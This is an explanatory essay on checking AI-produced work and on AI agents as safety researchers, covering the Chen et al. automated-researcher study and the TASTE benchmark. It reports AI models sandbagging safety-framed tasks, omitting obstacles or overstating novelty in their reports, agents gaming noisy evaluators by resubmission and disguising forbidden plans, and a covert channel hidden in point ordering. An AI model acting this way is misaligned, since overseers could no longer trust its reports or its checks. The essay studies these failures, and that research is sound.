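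Users still have to trust the kernel, Comparator, the sandbox and the statement they wrote. But they can examine these once and reuse the software for every proof, instead of judging the honesty of each new AI system.

The guarantee covers only the tested property. The cap set check, for example, accepts the 512 points in any order. A system could use the order to send about 3,875 bits, enough for a paragraph of text, to another program that reads the file. Sorting the list before passing it on would remove the message, but someone has to think of doing that. If the evaluator is flawed, the second condition fails and even the tested property is uncertain.

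Claims by the system or its makers about the object also need separate evidence. In its assessment of biological risks from Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic found that the model overestimated the novelty of minor variations on existing work (quoted by thezvi in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*). OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when reporting on their work (quoted by thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*). People make such errors too. OpenAI had Lean proofs for all of its "Ten advances" but still had to reword its claim about a decade without progress.

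A test also cannot reveal what a system held back. thezvi's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* describes an OpenAI evaluation in which the model completed about 16% of the requirements when the tasks were framed as capabilities research, but only 10% when otherwise matched tasks were framed as safety research.

The argument also applies to few of the questions that safety researchers most want to answer. "This model will not deceive its users" is a claim about every future conversation, and nobody has turned it into a property that a program can test exactly.

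### AI systems as safety researchers

Some safety problems do have approximate tests. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, studied ten such problems, including deception, flattery of users and compliance with disguised harmful requests. For each problem, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They proposed training methods, tried each one on a small open model for about 30 minutes, and saw the scores before proposing more.

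Each method's score combined its results on three to five benchmarks. A separate evaluator calculated how much of the gap between the original score and a perfect score the method had closed on each benchmark. Going from 60% to 80%, for instance, closes half the gap. The evaluator then took the geometric mean of these shares, so a method that closed 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third scored zero. The evaluator also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

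On all ten failures, the top method also improved results on another benchmark the agents had never seen. The selected methods also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. For seven of the failures, 28 safety researchers had contributed 30 ideas, spending up to eight hours on each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average.

The comparison was unequal because the researchers could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scored methods, a selection that favours lucky scores. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the test of general abilities. Chen and colleagues therefore treat the result as evidence that agents can supply many promising methods for people to refine, rather than as a direct comparison.

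The agents also cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier score. Resubmitting can't work against an exact check, which gives the same answer every time, but it can work against a noisy benchmark. In other cases, agents imitated the format of the benchmarks in their training data or tried to disguise a forbidden plan. Claude Opus 4.8, the model behind the agents, also approved their code and reviewed the suspected cheating, so the experiment still depended on trusting that model.

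### Choosing between safety proposals

Models did much worse when they had to judge research without running it. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models which of two AI safety proposals experienced researchers would prefer. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and ten researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark contains 92 pairs of proposals for which a researcher was strongly confident and gave scores at least two points apart.

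Claude Fable 5 did best, choosing the preferred proposal 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers. No other model was clearly better than chance. With 92 pairs, random guessing would score between about 40% and 60% in 95% of tests, so even Fable 5's result is at the edge of that range. Fable 5 was also the only model that improved with more reasoning both when comparing two proposals and when scoring them one at a time. In the comparisons, its accuracy rose from 48% at low effort to 60% at maximum effort.

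Some of the errors have identifiable causes. Baig and colleagues found that swapping the order of two proposals could change a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to. Removing the question raised accuracy by 17 points on the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same one.

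The standard is uncertain because it consists of researchers' opinions, not the results of the proposed research. Before discussion and filtering, the researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time. A commenter on the LessWrong post *TASTE* objects that the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and that the models had little room to reason and no web search. The schedule did allow only ten minutes, six for reading and four for discussion.

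### Comparing the two studies

Claude Opus 4.8 powered the successful agents and was also among the models that scored near chance on TASTE. The contrast therefore can't come entirely from using different models. But the tasks differ in several other ways:

| | Automated researchers | TASTE |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Invent and test training methods | Choose between two written proposals |
| Feedback | A score after each attempt | None |
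| Standard of success | Benchmarks of model behaviour | Researchers' preferences |
| Size of project | About 30 minutes of training | Based on proposals for four-month projects |

Feedback alone could explain much of the difference. Suppose only 5% of an agent's ideas work and it can't tell which. If it picks one idea, it succeeds 5% of the time, but if it makes 150 independent attempts and can test each one reliably, it finds at least one that works 99.95% of the time. The agents' results therefore do not show that they can judge untested research well, and TASTE does not show that they would fail if they could run experiments.

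*TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) comes closer to measuring judgement by its results. In eight tasks from AI development, a model designed experiments and interpreted the outcomes, while a fixed coding agent ran the experiments. Claude Opus 5.5 matched the best human expert attempts with 2.3 times less computation, although the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37. This suggests that models can choose experiments well when each one returns a result, but the tasks were not safety proposals.

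A more direct comparison would be to carry out both proposals in each TASTE pair and see whether models or researchers had predicted the more successful one. This would be expensive because the projects take four months, and for many safety questions people would first have to agree on how to measure success.
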